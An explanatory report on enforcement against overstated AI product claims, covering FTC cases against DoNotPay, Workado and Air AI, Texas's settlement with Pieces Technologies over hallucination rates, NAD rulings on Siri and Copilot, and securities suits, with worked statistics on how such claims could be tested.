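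The remaining route to compensation for an ordinary deceptive advertisement is slow. The FTC must first win an administrative case and obtain a final cease and desist order. It can then sue in federal court under section 19 for money to compensate consumers, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can stop an advertisement without such proof. The FTC might be able to meet this standard against Workado, which had access to the students' other results, but a company that honestly misunderstood a benchmark could probably keep its revenue, which would be $588,000 a year for a vendor with 1,000 subscribers at $49 a month.

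The FTC can collect civil penalties from companies that violate a final order. When it announced the Workado settlement, the maximum was $53,088 for each violation, so a second unsupported accuracy claim could cost a company much more than the first.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each.

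Congress could restore the FTC's former power. Senate Democrats introduced the Consumer Protection Remedies Act in April 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell's third such attempt since the ruling, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats introduce bill to restore FTC's 13(b) authority* (2026). At a hearing that week, the FTC's chair, a Trump appointee, agreed that Congress should act quickly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

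## Pieces Technologies: what a hallucination rate has to mean

Workado's accuracy figure at least had a clear meaning, since either a person or a machine wrote each text. Errors are harder to define when software summarizes a patient's medical record. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold such software to hospitals, advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that an AI system presents as fact. The Texas attorney general challenged the figure in 2024.

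### The advertised rates

Pieces' software drafts summaries that doctors, nurses and case managers use when they hand over patients or plan discharges. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that the software had written more than 1 million summaries within seven months of going live. The company reported a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%" and said that its contracts guaranteed the low rate. Its chief executive said the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

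A headline point in the same announcement gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. As a fraction, .001 is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, so the two figures agree. The figure Texas objected to was 0.001%, with a percent sign, which is 1 in 100,000, or 100 times lower. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same rate. Pieces may have improved its software between the two claims, or someone may have added a percent sign. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. In 5.4 million summaries, the lower rate would allow up to 54 severe errors and the higher one up to 5,400.

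The Texas Attorney General's Office announced the settlement on September 18, 2024. It said its investigation had found Pieces' accuracy claims deceptive, but described the metrics more cautiously as "likely inaccurate". Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

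That agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise that Texas accepts instead of suing under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Act does not treat such a promise as an admission, but breaking it later is prima facie evidence of a violation. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the Act allows up to $10,000 per violation, as The National Law Review points out. The assurance lasts five years, and Pieces could ask the attorney general to rescind it after one year.

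### What counts as a severe hallucination

The rate is the number of severe hallucinations found divided by the number of outputs checked. A vendor must make several choices before calculating it, and each can change the result.

The first is how much the software may infer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes counting a statement in a clinical note as supported if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the patient's symptoms. A drug or dose with no basis in the conversation would still be a hallucination. If a patient describes a burning pain after meals and the software writes "suspected acid reflux", a strict reviewer would call that a hallucination because nobody mentioned reflux, but this rule would probably allow it. The rule is sensible, but a vendor could adopt it and lower its hallucination rate without improving its software.

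Reviewers also use the word differently. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians noted 11 cases of hallucinated, inaccurate or incorrect information in AI-written summaries of simulated records, but they labeled only one a hallucination. The software had written that the dose of a diabetes drug was increased because the patient's condition was getting worse, when it was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

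A hallucination rate also excludes omissions, although leaving out an allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* includes results from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%.

Deciding which hallucinations are severe also takes judgment. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary that wrongly reports vomiting. The error could change the treatment if the summary says the patient was vomiting, but probably won't if it says the patient's wife was. Asgari and colleagues classed a hallucination as major if it could affect diagnosis or management, and 44% of the hallucinations they found were major. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow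 for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that a Japanese hospital using the same criteria classed 10 of 19 as major. If about half of Pieces' hallucinations were also severe, its claim would imply fewer than one hallucination of any kind in 50,000 summaries. Either its software was far better than the systems in these studies, or Pieces was counting differently.

One way to count differently is to change the denominator. In Asgari's results, major hallucinations affected about 0.65% of sentences (1.47% × 44%), or 1 in 155. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors are independent of one another, the share of notes with at least one major hallucination is

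1 − (1 − 0.0065)³⁰ ≈ 18%

A vendor could report either figure for the same software.

A measured hallucination rate also depends on who finds the errors. In Pieces' 2023 announcement, a doctor at a customer hospital praised the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries. Edits are easy to count, but a busy doctor who doesn't notice an invented symptom won't correct it. Suppose software makes 500 severe errors in 1 million summaries and users report five of them. A company that divides reported errors by all summaries would advertise a rate of 1 in 200,000, when the true rate is 1 in 2,000.

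A rate is much easier to interpret if these choices are visible. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, defined hallucinations as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information and found them in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). One of the errors was flagging an oxygen level as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude. Readers can disagree with the definition and still know what the rate measures.

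### How many summaries someone has to check

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. The true rate might still be above zero. If it is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

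*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If it found one, it would have to check about 474,000 in total.

The last column of the table uses a figure from Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. In a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the healthcare AI company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary.

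| Advertised rate of severe errors | Summaries to check, with no severe error found | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million hours |

Reviewers looking only for severe errors would work faster, but even at five minutes each, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours. Abridge, which also sells software for writing clinical notes, says that more than 1,000 hours of human validation went into the safeguards it uses to correct its AI's first drafts. At 92 minutes each, 1,000 hours would cover about 650 summaries.

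A vendor could use another AI system to look for errors, but would have to know how many that system misses. Mendel's detector, Hypercube, tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations, though it also caught some that human experts had missed. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that general-purpose detectors struggle with clinical text. Some of the tests used conversations from which the researchers had deleted facts, so that the summaries contained unsupported statements. If a detector misses half of all severe errors, the vendor has to check twice as many summaries, or 600,000.

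Disproving such a claim is much easier. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would contain a severe error only about 1% of the time. A hospital that found one in such a sample would have strong evidence against Pieces' figure, and perhaps a claim under the contractual guarantee. But the two sides would first have to agree on what "severe" meant, and the sample would have to be random, because an error discovered because a patient was harmed is weak evidence about the rate.

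### Disclosure instead of a ban

The assurance lets Pieces go on advertising a hallucination rate. If the company uses a metric to market its generative AI products, it must either disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check the products' performance and keep its claims in line with the findings. Pieces also agreed to make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software.

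The FTC's orders against Workado and IntelliVision ban unsupported claims but don't require the companies to show customers their evidence. Texas requires Pieces to show customers how it calculated its hallucination rate, but doesn't specify how many summaries it must check.

Disclosure could still be quite demanding. Suppose Pieces published this explanation: "A severe hallucination is an invented statement that two doctors agree could change a patient's treatment. We checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries and found none." Anyone who knew the 3/*n* rule could see that this evidence supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 but not one below 1 in 100,000. Hospitals employ statisticians who could do that calculation. Most students buying an AI-text detector could not, so disclosure is a better remedy for Pieces' customers than it would have been for Workado's.

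The weakness of the disclosure requirement is that a company can meet it by fully disclosing a poor method. If Pieces explained that it counted only the errors users reported, it would comply, but a hurried buyer might still remember only the headline figure. An auditor would help with that, but would face the same arithmetic and still have to choose a definition of hallucination.

Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and launched SmarterNotes, a new product that builds on Pieces' software. Texas has since used the same Act against other technology companies. The suits described in Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) include claims about surveillance by Hisense televisions and harmful videos on TikTok, which raise different questions from claims about an error rate.

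### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies that sell legal research software also advertised their products as free or nearly free of hallucinations, without agreeing on what the word meant. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero".

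In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, disagreements between courts, overturned cases and questions based on a false premise. Legally trained reviewers graded the answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

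| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why a hallucination rate needs to be reported with a refusal rate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

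A fourth reviewer independently regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is high enough to show that a tool with a 17% or 33% hallucination rate is not hallucination-free, but too low to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucinations, so their percentages don't estimate how often lawyers met hallucinations in ordinary work. The results are also out of date, since LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool by the time the paper's June 2024 edition appeared.

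LexisNexis had a reasonable defense, because it claimed only that its "linked legal citations" were hallucination-free, and the links did lead to real documents. Lawyers had heard about colleagues whom judges punished for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, so many of them may have taken "hallucination" to mean an invented case. The researchers thought this reading was far too narrow. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. An FTC case would depend on whether a reasonable lawyer could expect a "hallucination-free" citation to support the answer. A competitor suing under the Lanham Act would probably need to survey lawyers to prove that they understood the claim that way.

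Customers cannot sue under the Lanham Act, although Magesh and colleagues warned vendors that both customers and competitors could. A law firm that bought one of these tools would have to sue for breach of contract, for misrepresentation or under state consumer law. Casetext's broader promise that its assistant did not make up facts would be easier to challenge than LexisNexis's, but the study did not test that assistant. When LexisNexis launched its second version, it kept the narrow claim and made the limit more explicit: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

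## DoNotPay, Air AI, Siri and Copilot: human comparisons, demonstrations and surveys

DoNotPay sold AI legal help to people who had no lawyer. Its advertisements called the product "the world's first robot lawyer" and gave no error rate. Unlike the lawyers who bought a "hallucination-free" research tool, most of DoNotPay's customers could not check the answers they got.

Companies often advertise AI software by comparing it to a person, showing it at work in a video, or reporting that users like it. Between 2024 and 2026 the FTC and the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's review body, challenged claims of all three kinds.

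### A robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a service that handled legal matters and chores such as claiming rebates. Its website promised "ironclad" demand letters and said customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. It also displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that described the robot lawyer's work as "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a high-school student wrote those words for a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their articles.

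A DoNotPay subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault had to give the chatbot only a short phrase describing it. The chatbot then invited questions but answered all of them with the same message about updating personal details. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be expensive. A lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, because a victim who waits too long loses the right to sue. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had led customers to think its software checked for such deadlines.

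The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not hired an attorney to check them. The software combined a chatbot, a language-processing model and a connection to ChatGPT. None of these was trained on a complete and current collection of American law.

The FTC read DoNotPay's advertisements together and concluded that they promised software that would apply the relevant law to each subscriber's situation, as a lawyer does. It did not rely on the phrase "robot lawyer" alone, which DoNotPay might have defended as puffery that no one would take literally. As with Workado, the FTC charged that the promise was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to prove that the letters were worse than a lawyer's.

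It called two other claims false. DoNotPay offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the software could not do. The company also advertised features, such as copyright protection, that subscribers did not get.

The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in 2021. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but it was still in the company's advertising in late 2023.

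The FTC approved a final order 5–0 in January 2025, requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and told SiliconANGLE (2024) that they concerned "a few hundred customers" and services it had long since dropped. If that description is right, the payment was large, since it equals about a year of fees from 900 subscribers. Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing. After the *AMG Capital* ruling, the FTC would have had difficulty winning money from DoNotPay in court, but companies can still agree to pay.

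### Testing a claim of human-level work

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay may compare its software to a lawyer again once it has competent and reliable evidence. This requirement covers every professional service it sells online, including accounting, translation and medicine. The FTC (2025) declined requests from two advocacy groups for audits and for warnings about inaccurate legal advice, so DoNotPay would have to design its own test. The FTC later also refused to require outside testing of Workado's detector.

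If DoNotPay wanted to advertise that its software writes demand letters as well as a lawyer, it could collect 200 real disputes and have both the software and a lawyer write a letter for each. Other lawyers would then decide whether each letter was fit to send, without knowing which ones the software wrote.

The FTC faulted DoNotPay's chatbot for never asking for the facts. A fair test would therefore have the software interview clients who don't know which details matter. If DoNotPay gave it a neat summary of the facts, the letter might be excellent because someone had already done the hard part.

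DoNotPay would also have to decide which kind of lawyer to compare its service with. A tired generalist is easier to match than a specialist in small claims. Most readers would probably take "a lawyer" to mean a competent one who handles that sort of dispute. Under the reasoning Commissioner Ferguson applied to IntelliVision's use of "bias", DoNotPay would need evidence for every reasonable reading of "a lawyer".

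Suppose the graders approve 90% of the lawyers' letters and 88% of the software's. With 200 letters on each side, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about six percentage points, so the software could be eight points worse. A company cannot show that two things are equal just by failing to find a difference, because a small test can easily miss one. It has to say in advance how large a gap it would still call "as well as a lawyer", and then grade enough letters to rule out a bigger one. If that gap is five points, and the software and the lawyers both score 90%, it needs about 280 letters from each.

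The graders should also record how serious each failure is. A clumsy letter does little harm, but a client who misses a filing deadline can lose the whole claim.

A legal assistant built on one of the latest models might pass such a test, but its seller would still have to run the test before advertising the result.

### Air AI and the "entire job"

Air AI, a company in Phoenix, claimed that its telephone software could "do the entire job of a full time agent". It said the software could hold conversations of up to 40 minutes, sounded human and remembered everything. A marketing video compared the software with the "average rep", who takes vacations and needs 3.2 months to get up to speed, and claimed that the software offered "above average performance out of the gate". Air AI's chart cited web pages for some of the salesperson's shortcomings but no source for the software's performance.

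The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that Air AI's software often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address, and that users had to script an answer to every question a caller might ask. One buyer allegedly spent months preparing a version to show to a building company, then decided he could not show it because it read out parts of the script that callers were not supposed to hear, hung up on people and made up answers when he had not supplied any.

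Air AI could have tested its claim cheaply by randomly dividing sales leads between its software and human staff and counting the appointments each booked. The test would have needed many calls. If salespeople book an appointment on 5% of calls, 1,000 calls on each side give a margin of error of about two percentage points for the difference, so the software could appear to match the staff while booking almost 40% fewer appointments. To support the word "entire", Air AI would also have needed evidence on the rest of what a sales agent does, such as answering unexpected questions.

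Customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, or up to $100,000 for a license to resell the software. The FTC put the total at roughly $19 million. It alleged that Air AI told buyers they could earn up to $10 million a month from a single very large client, and that the company rarely paid the refunds it had guaranteed. The FTC put individual losses at up to $100,000 in its complaint, but at up to $250,000 in its announcement of the case (FTC, 2025).

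These promises about earnings and refunds helped the FTC seek money. The agency accused Air AI of breaking FTC rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. When a seller breaks one of those rules, the FTC can ask a court for compensation without first winning an administrative case.

The FTC and Air AI settled in March 2026. The proposed order, which takes effect when the judge signs it, would ban Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment. They would pay only $50,000 of that because they cannot afford more. One of the owners told customers in August 2024 that the company was out of cash and could not pay refunds, but the FTC says the company kept selling licenses. The FTC never had to measure how well the software compared with a salesperson, and the order leaves that question open.

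### Siri and "Available Now"

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that it said would come with the iPhone 16 that September. Some of the most heavily advertised features were improvements to Siri, its voice assistant. Apple's website labeled the features "Available Now", but they arrived in stages.

| Feature | When it reached iPhone owners |
|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence features | October 28, 2024 |
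| Image tools; ChatGPT inside Siri | December 11, 2024 |
| Priority Notifications, which put important alerts first | March 31, 2025 |
| A Siri that understands the screen, draws on personal information and works across apps | June 2026, in a test version of iOS 27 |

The first three dates come from the National Advertising Division's *Final Decision* (2025), and the last from PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share*.

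NAD opened the case without a complaint from a competitor. Apple pointed out that a footnote led readers to a notice at the bottom of the page, which said that some features would arrive "in the coming months". NAD found that the notice was too inconspicuous and contradicted the headline. The later release of most features did not justify the claim, because an advertiser must be able to support a statement about availability when making it.

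Apple then added a sentence in bold under each Siri claim, saying that the feature was "in development and will be available with a future software update". NAD accepted this, so the descriptions could stay on the page, now presented as plans. Apple disagreed with NAD's findings about features it had since released, but agreed to follow its recommendations.

NAD had also asked whether a commercial called "More Personal Siri" accurately showed what Siri could do. Apple permanently withdrew the commercial, so NAD did not rule on it. The dispute over SAP's alleged mock-up for Waste Management also ended without a decision, and there is still little authority on staged demonstrations of AI. Genuine footage is harder to judge than faked footage. If an assistant completes a request once in 20 attempts and the company films the success, the footage is real, but viewers will expect the assistant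 to do the same for them. Fleischaker lists demonstrations that imply performance the AI cannot consistently deliver among the recurring themes of NAD's AI cases.

Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action against Apple in a California federal court in March 2025, and seven related suits followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The buyers wanted money because, they claimed, Apple's advertising had misled them into paying a premium for their phones, as The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) explains. On that theory a buyer loses money on the day of purchase, so late delivery of the Siri features might reduce the loss without removing it. The buyers' lawyers nevertheless counted the timing of the features' release among the risks of continuing the case.

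Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting fault, to settle a class action over promised Siri features. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026 without deciding whether Apple had misled anyone (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers people in the United States who bought any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or a 15 Pro Max between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. Five of the named plaintiffs objected that some buyers had much stronger claims than others. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the promised features were worth the same on every phone.

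Owners are entitled to $25 a phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the buyers' lawyers estimated in November that claimants would get at least $61 a phone. Before legal fees, $250 million would cover 10 million phones at $25 or about 4 million at $61. The deadline for claims is December 21, 2026, but nobody will be paid until the court gives final approval, and the hearing is set for September 29, 2027.

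### Copilot and what users say

Unlike the new Siri, Microsoft 365 Copilot was on sale when Microsoft advertised it. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, and NAD found good support for the claims that it could summarize documents and draft new ones. Microsoft had more trouble with its survey claim that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks, respectively.

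Microsoft's claim that Copilot users said they were more productive was literally true. But the National Advertising Division's (NAD) *Final Decision* (2025) explains that a literally true claim can still mislead in context, and that an advertiser needs objective tests if its claim conveys an objective result as well as users' impressions. This claim could convey such a result to a company that buys Copilot so its employees get more done. BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, said in its May 2025 summary of the ruling that the study showed a perception of productivity, which was not a good fit for an objective claim.

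User satisfaction with an AI tool is not enough to show that it improves productivity. *Microsoft Copilot Study* (Ticong, 2025) describes a trial at the UK's Department for Business and Trade in which staff were largely satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no evidence of productivity gains. The trial relied on usage data, diaries and interviews, so it may have missed real gains.

The increase from 67% to 75% is also weaker evidence than it looks because it could come from dissatisfied users dropping out, although NAD did not discuss this. Suppose 100 people start using Copilot and 67 say it makes them more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using it and nobody changes their mind, 67 of the remaining 89 users, or 75%, will say it makes them more productive. A better study would give Copilot to a randomly chosen half of the employees who wanted it, and compare how much work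 of equal quality the two halves finished.

Microsoft had also published numerical claims, including everyday tasks done 29% faster, first drafts written 43% faster and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years. It discontinued those claims, some of them before the inquiry began, according to MediaPost's *NAD Calls Out Microsoft For Misleading Copilot Productivity Claims*.

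Microsoft claimed that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data", but Business Chat, the chatbot version, could not create a Word document or a PowerPoint presentation. Users had to copy and paste its text into those programs. NAD also objected to this omission and recommended that Microsoft disclose the limitation clearly.

Microsoft won an argument about file sizes. Copilot could summarize documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite up to about 3,000, but the advertisements mentioned neither limit. NAD thought they implied that no important limit existed. However, Microsoft produced customer feedback and a typical week's usage data, which showed that very few requests failed because a file was too big, and NAD accepted that the limits did not affect how people used the product. Such evidence helps a defendant because it directly addresses materiality. But users who have learned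 that long files fail will stop trying them, and the data leaves out prospective buyers, such as someone who wants the software for 300-page contracts.

Microsoft also argued that its customers were businesses, which typically spent about nine months in a sales process and could ask questions. NAD replied that the sales process cannot correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer in. The FTC likewise holds that later information does not cure a deceptive first contact.

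### The FTC after Operation AI Comply

The FTC's case against DoNotPay was one of five it announced in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply, according to Quartz. The agency's leadership changed the following January, and two law firms have since described the agency's direction in ways that seem to conflict.

Fleischaker, of Holland & Knight, wrote in August 2026 that scrutiny had intensified. She counted more than a dozen AI-washing cases begun in 2025 and stressed that many of the latest concerned claims made to business buyers. But Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) says that the FTC has apparently almost stopped bringing cases against AI companies "for the capabilities of their products".

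Skadden's sentence is about cases against a company because of what its product enables users to do, though out of context it sounds like permission to exaggerate. The same article says that the FTC continues to pursue false statements about AI products, and mentions a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool made websites comply with accessibility guidelines.

Skadden's main example is Rytr, another of the five original cases. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a short prompt into a customer review with details the user had never supplied. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive shoppers and that offering such a service was unfair. It did not accuse Rytr of overstating what the software could do.

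In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the agency set aside the Rytr order on its own initiative, which Skadden says it had done only once or twice before in two decades. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the agency did so because the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or should have known that users would break the law.

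Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the Rytr order in 2024 but voted with the other four commissioners to approve the DoNotPay order a few weeks later. So he already distinguished false claims from products that others might misuse before the change of administration. This is good news for anyone who wants accuracy claims to be enforceable, because DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI are all false-claim cases, the kind he supports.

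The FTC continued to pursue such cases in 2026. It settled with Air AI in March. In May it brought the "Active Listening" case against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which had told advertisers that their AI service could target people based on conversations picked up by smart devices. According to DiResta, the FTC alleges that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The service's customers were businesses, as one would expect from Fleischaker's account.

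The word "intensified" is harder to support. Of the five matters DiResta discusses, only Active Listening was new in 2026. The count for 2025 also depends on what qualifies as an AI-washing case, since Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case* called Air AI, filed in late August, only the third of the Trump administration. Most of the recent targets either sold something that barely existed or promised buyers large earnings. Workado and IntelliVision are still the FTC's main cases about whether a real test supported a real product's advertised performance.

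The FTC may be moving toward harder questions about accuracy. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems away from accurate answers without telling users. DiResta explains that under the proposal a wrong answer does not by itself break the law, but a company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. That reasoning would cover an advertised hallucination rate like Pieces Technologies', and it might cover statements by the largest developers. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were under FTC investigation by the autumn.

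## Investor suits: why most fail and how one succeeded

Apple's shareholders also sued over Siri. According to *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (Shikowitz, McCall and Massa, 2026), their complaint alleges that Apple promoted a "supercycle" of iPhone upgrades led by the new Siri when it had no working version and was not close to one. The phone buyers won their $250 million settlement without proving what anyone at Apple knew, but before the shareholders can demand internal documents, their complaint must include facts about what Apple's executives knew. Apple asked the judge to dismiss the suit, and the judge had not ruled by late May 2026.

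### What the complaint has to show

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA) in 1995 to make weak shareholder suits easier to dismiss. A complaint under Rule 10b-5 must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading when the company made it. The complaint must also give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter for each statement. In an ordinary fraud suit, such as Grouse River's against NetSuite, the plaintiff must be specific about the false statement but can allege in general terms that the speaker knew it was false.

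Judges deciding a motion to dismiss usually read the complaint in the plaintiff's favor, but under the PSLRA they also have to consider innocent explanations. The US Supreme Court held in *Tellabs* (2007) that the inference of scienter must be at least as compelling as any innocent one.

Suppose the invoice software company lists its shares and tells investors that its software is 98% accurate. The share price falls when customers complain. A complaint alleging that "the claim was false because customers found many errors" would fail because it omits how accurate the software was and who knew. A complaint alleging the following would probably survive: "In March the company's testers measured 90% accuracy on customer invoices. A former test engineer presented that result to the chief executive on April 2. On April 20 the chief executive told analysts that the software was 98% accurate."

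Most shareholders cannot write the second version. The PSLRA normally halts discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. The emails that damaged EDS and NetSuite came from the sellers' own files, which shareholders cannot see at that point. They depend on press reports, the company's own admissions and former employees. Saldamando and Villegas (2025), in *The Rise of AI Washing*, call former employees pivotal, citing a suit against the health data company Sema4. The court in that case relied mainly on former employees' accounts that the company had misrepresented its "state-of-the-art AI" data engine.

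Investors in an AI company might also hire an expert to test the product, but courts have not settled how far outside analysis can replace inside information. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), the Supreme Court dismissed two securities cases without answering the questions they raised about pleading. In one, the chipmaker Nvidia had objected to investors' use of an outside expert's estimates in place of the company's internal records. Running 1,000 invoices through the software can produce good evidence that the 98% figure is wrong, but it would not show what the chief executive knew.

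Defense lawyers concentrate on that gap. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Lucien, 2026) advises companies to argue that nobody can reliably predict how an AI project will turn out, and that a disappointing one is a failure of execution. If plaintiffs obtain messages in which engineers raised doubts, the paper recommends presenting them as proof of a healthy company that debates its problems. This argument is sometimes right, as it was about the staffing doubts at EDS. But it would not help much against a test result, such as an engineer's report of 90% accuracy, because that is a measurement and not part of a debate.

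Investors must also connect the false statement to their losses. Suppose the invoice company's shares fall from $50 to $40 on the day it admits to 90% accuracy. If shares in similar companies fall 6% that day, about $3 of the $10 has nothing to do with the admission. If the company also announces weak sales that morning, the investors will eventually have to show how much of the other $7 comes from the accuracy figure. (They might reply that sales were weak because the software misread invoices.)

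### Forecasts and opinions

On the statute's wording, meaningful warnings alone bring a forecast within the safe harbor, so a company may be protected even if the speaker privately doubted the forecast. Without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, and recklessness is not enough.

The warnings have to be specific to the company. King and colleagues recommend listing AI risks such as uncertain timelines and performance that degrades over time. They argue that if the company later announces one of these problems, the market learns nothing new, so investors can't treat the announcement as the moment the truth came out. A company can't use such warnings to hide a problem it already has. It tells a half-truth if it warns that accuracy "may" be lower on poor scans after its own tests have shown a drop to 90%.

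Forecasts and facts often appear in the same sentence. If the invoice company says "Our software is 98% accurate and will reach 99% by December," the safe harbor can protect only the second half. "We are on track for 99%" is harder to classify because it may also describe progress so far. Tense and wording can decide the case. In June 2025 a California federal judge dismissed investors' claims that Vicor, an electronics company, had misled them about an AI-related agreement with a major customer. Vicor had expressed expectations and had not assured investors of a concrete deal.

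Opinions get a different kind of protection. Under *Omnicare*, investors who argue that a sincere opinion misled them by omission have to identify the missing facts, such as an inquiry the company never made or a result it knew about. The Supreme Court called this "no small task". In one of its examples, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect the company to have taken some legal advice. But the company would not have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved.

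Suppose the invoice company says, "We believe our software is 98% accurate." If six tests gave 98% and one small trial gave 90%, the company could probably leave out the trial. The case is harder if all six tests used clean scans and only the trial used customers' invoices. Most of the tests still support the company's claim, but the omitted trial is the closest to what investors want to know, so they would have a good argument.

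Sky could use EDS's own records to show that nobody had done the analysis behind its delivery date. Shareholders have to know about the missing analysis before they see any records, which is why the words "we believe" protected GitLab so well.

### How often investors lose

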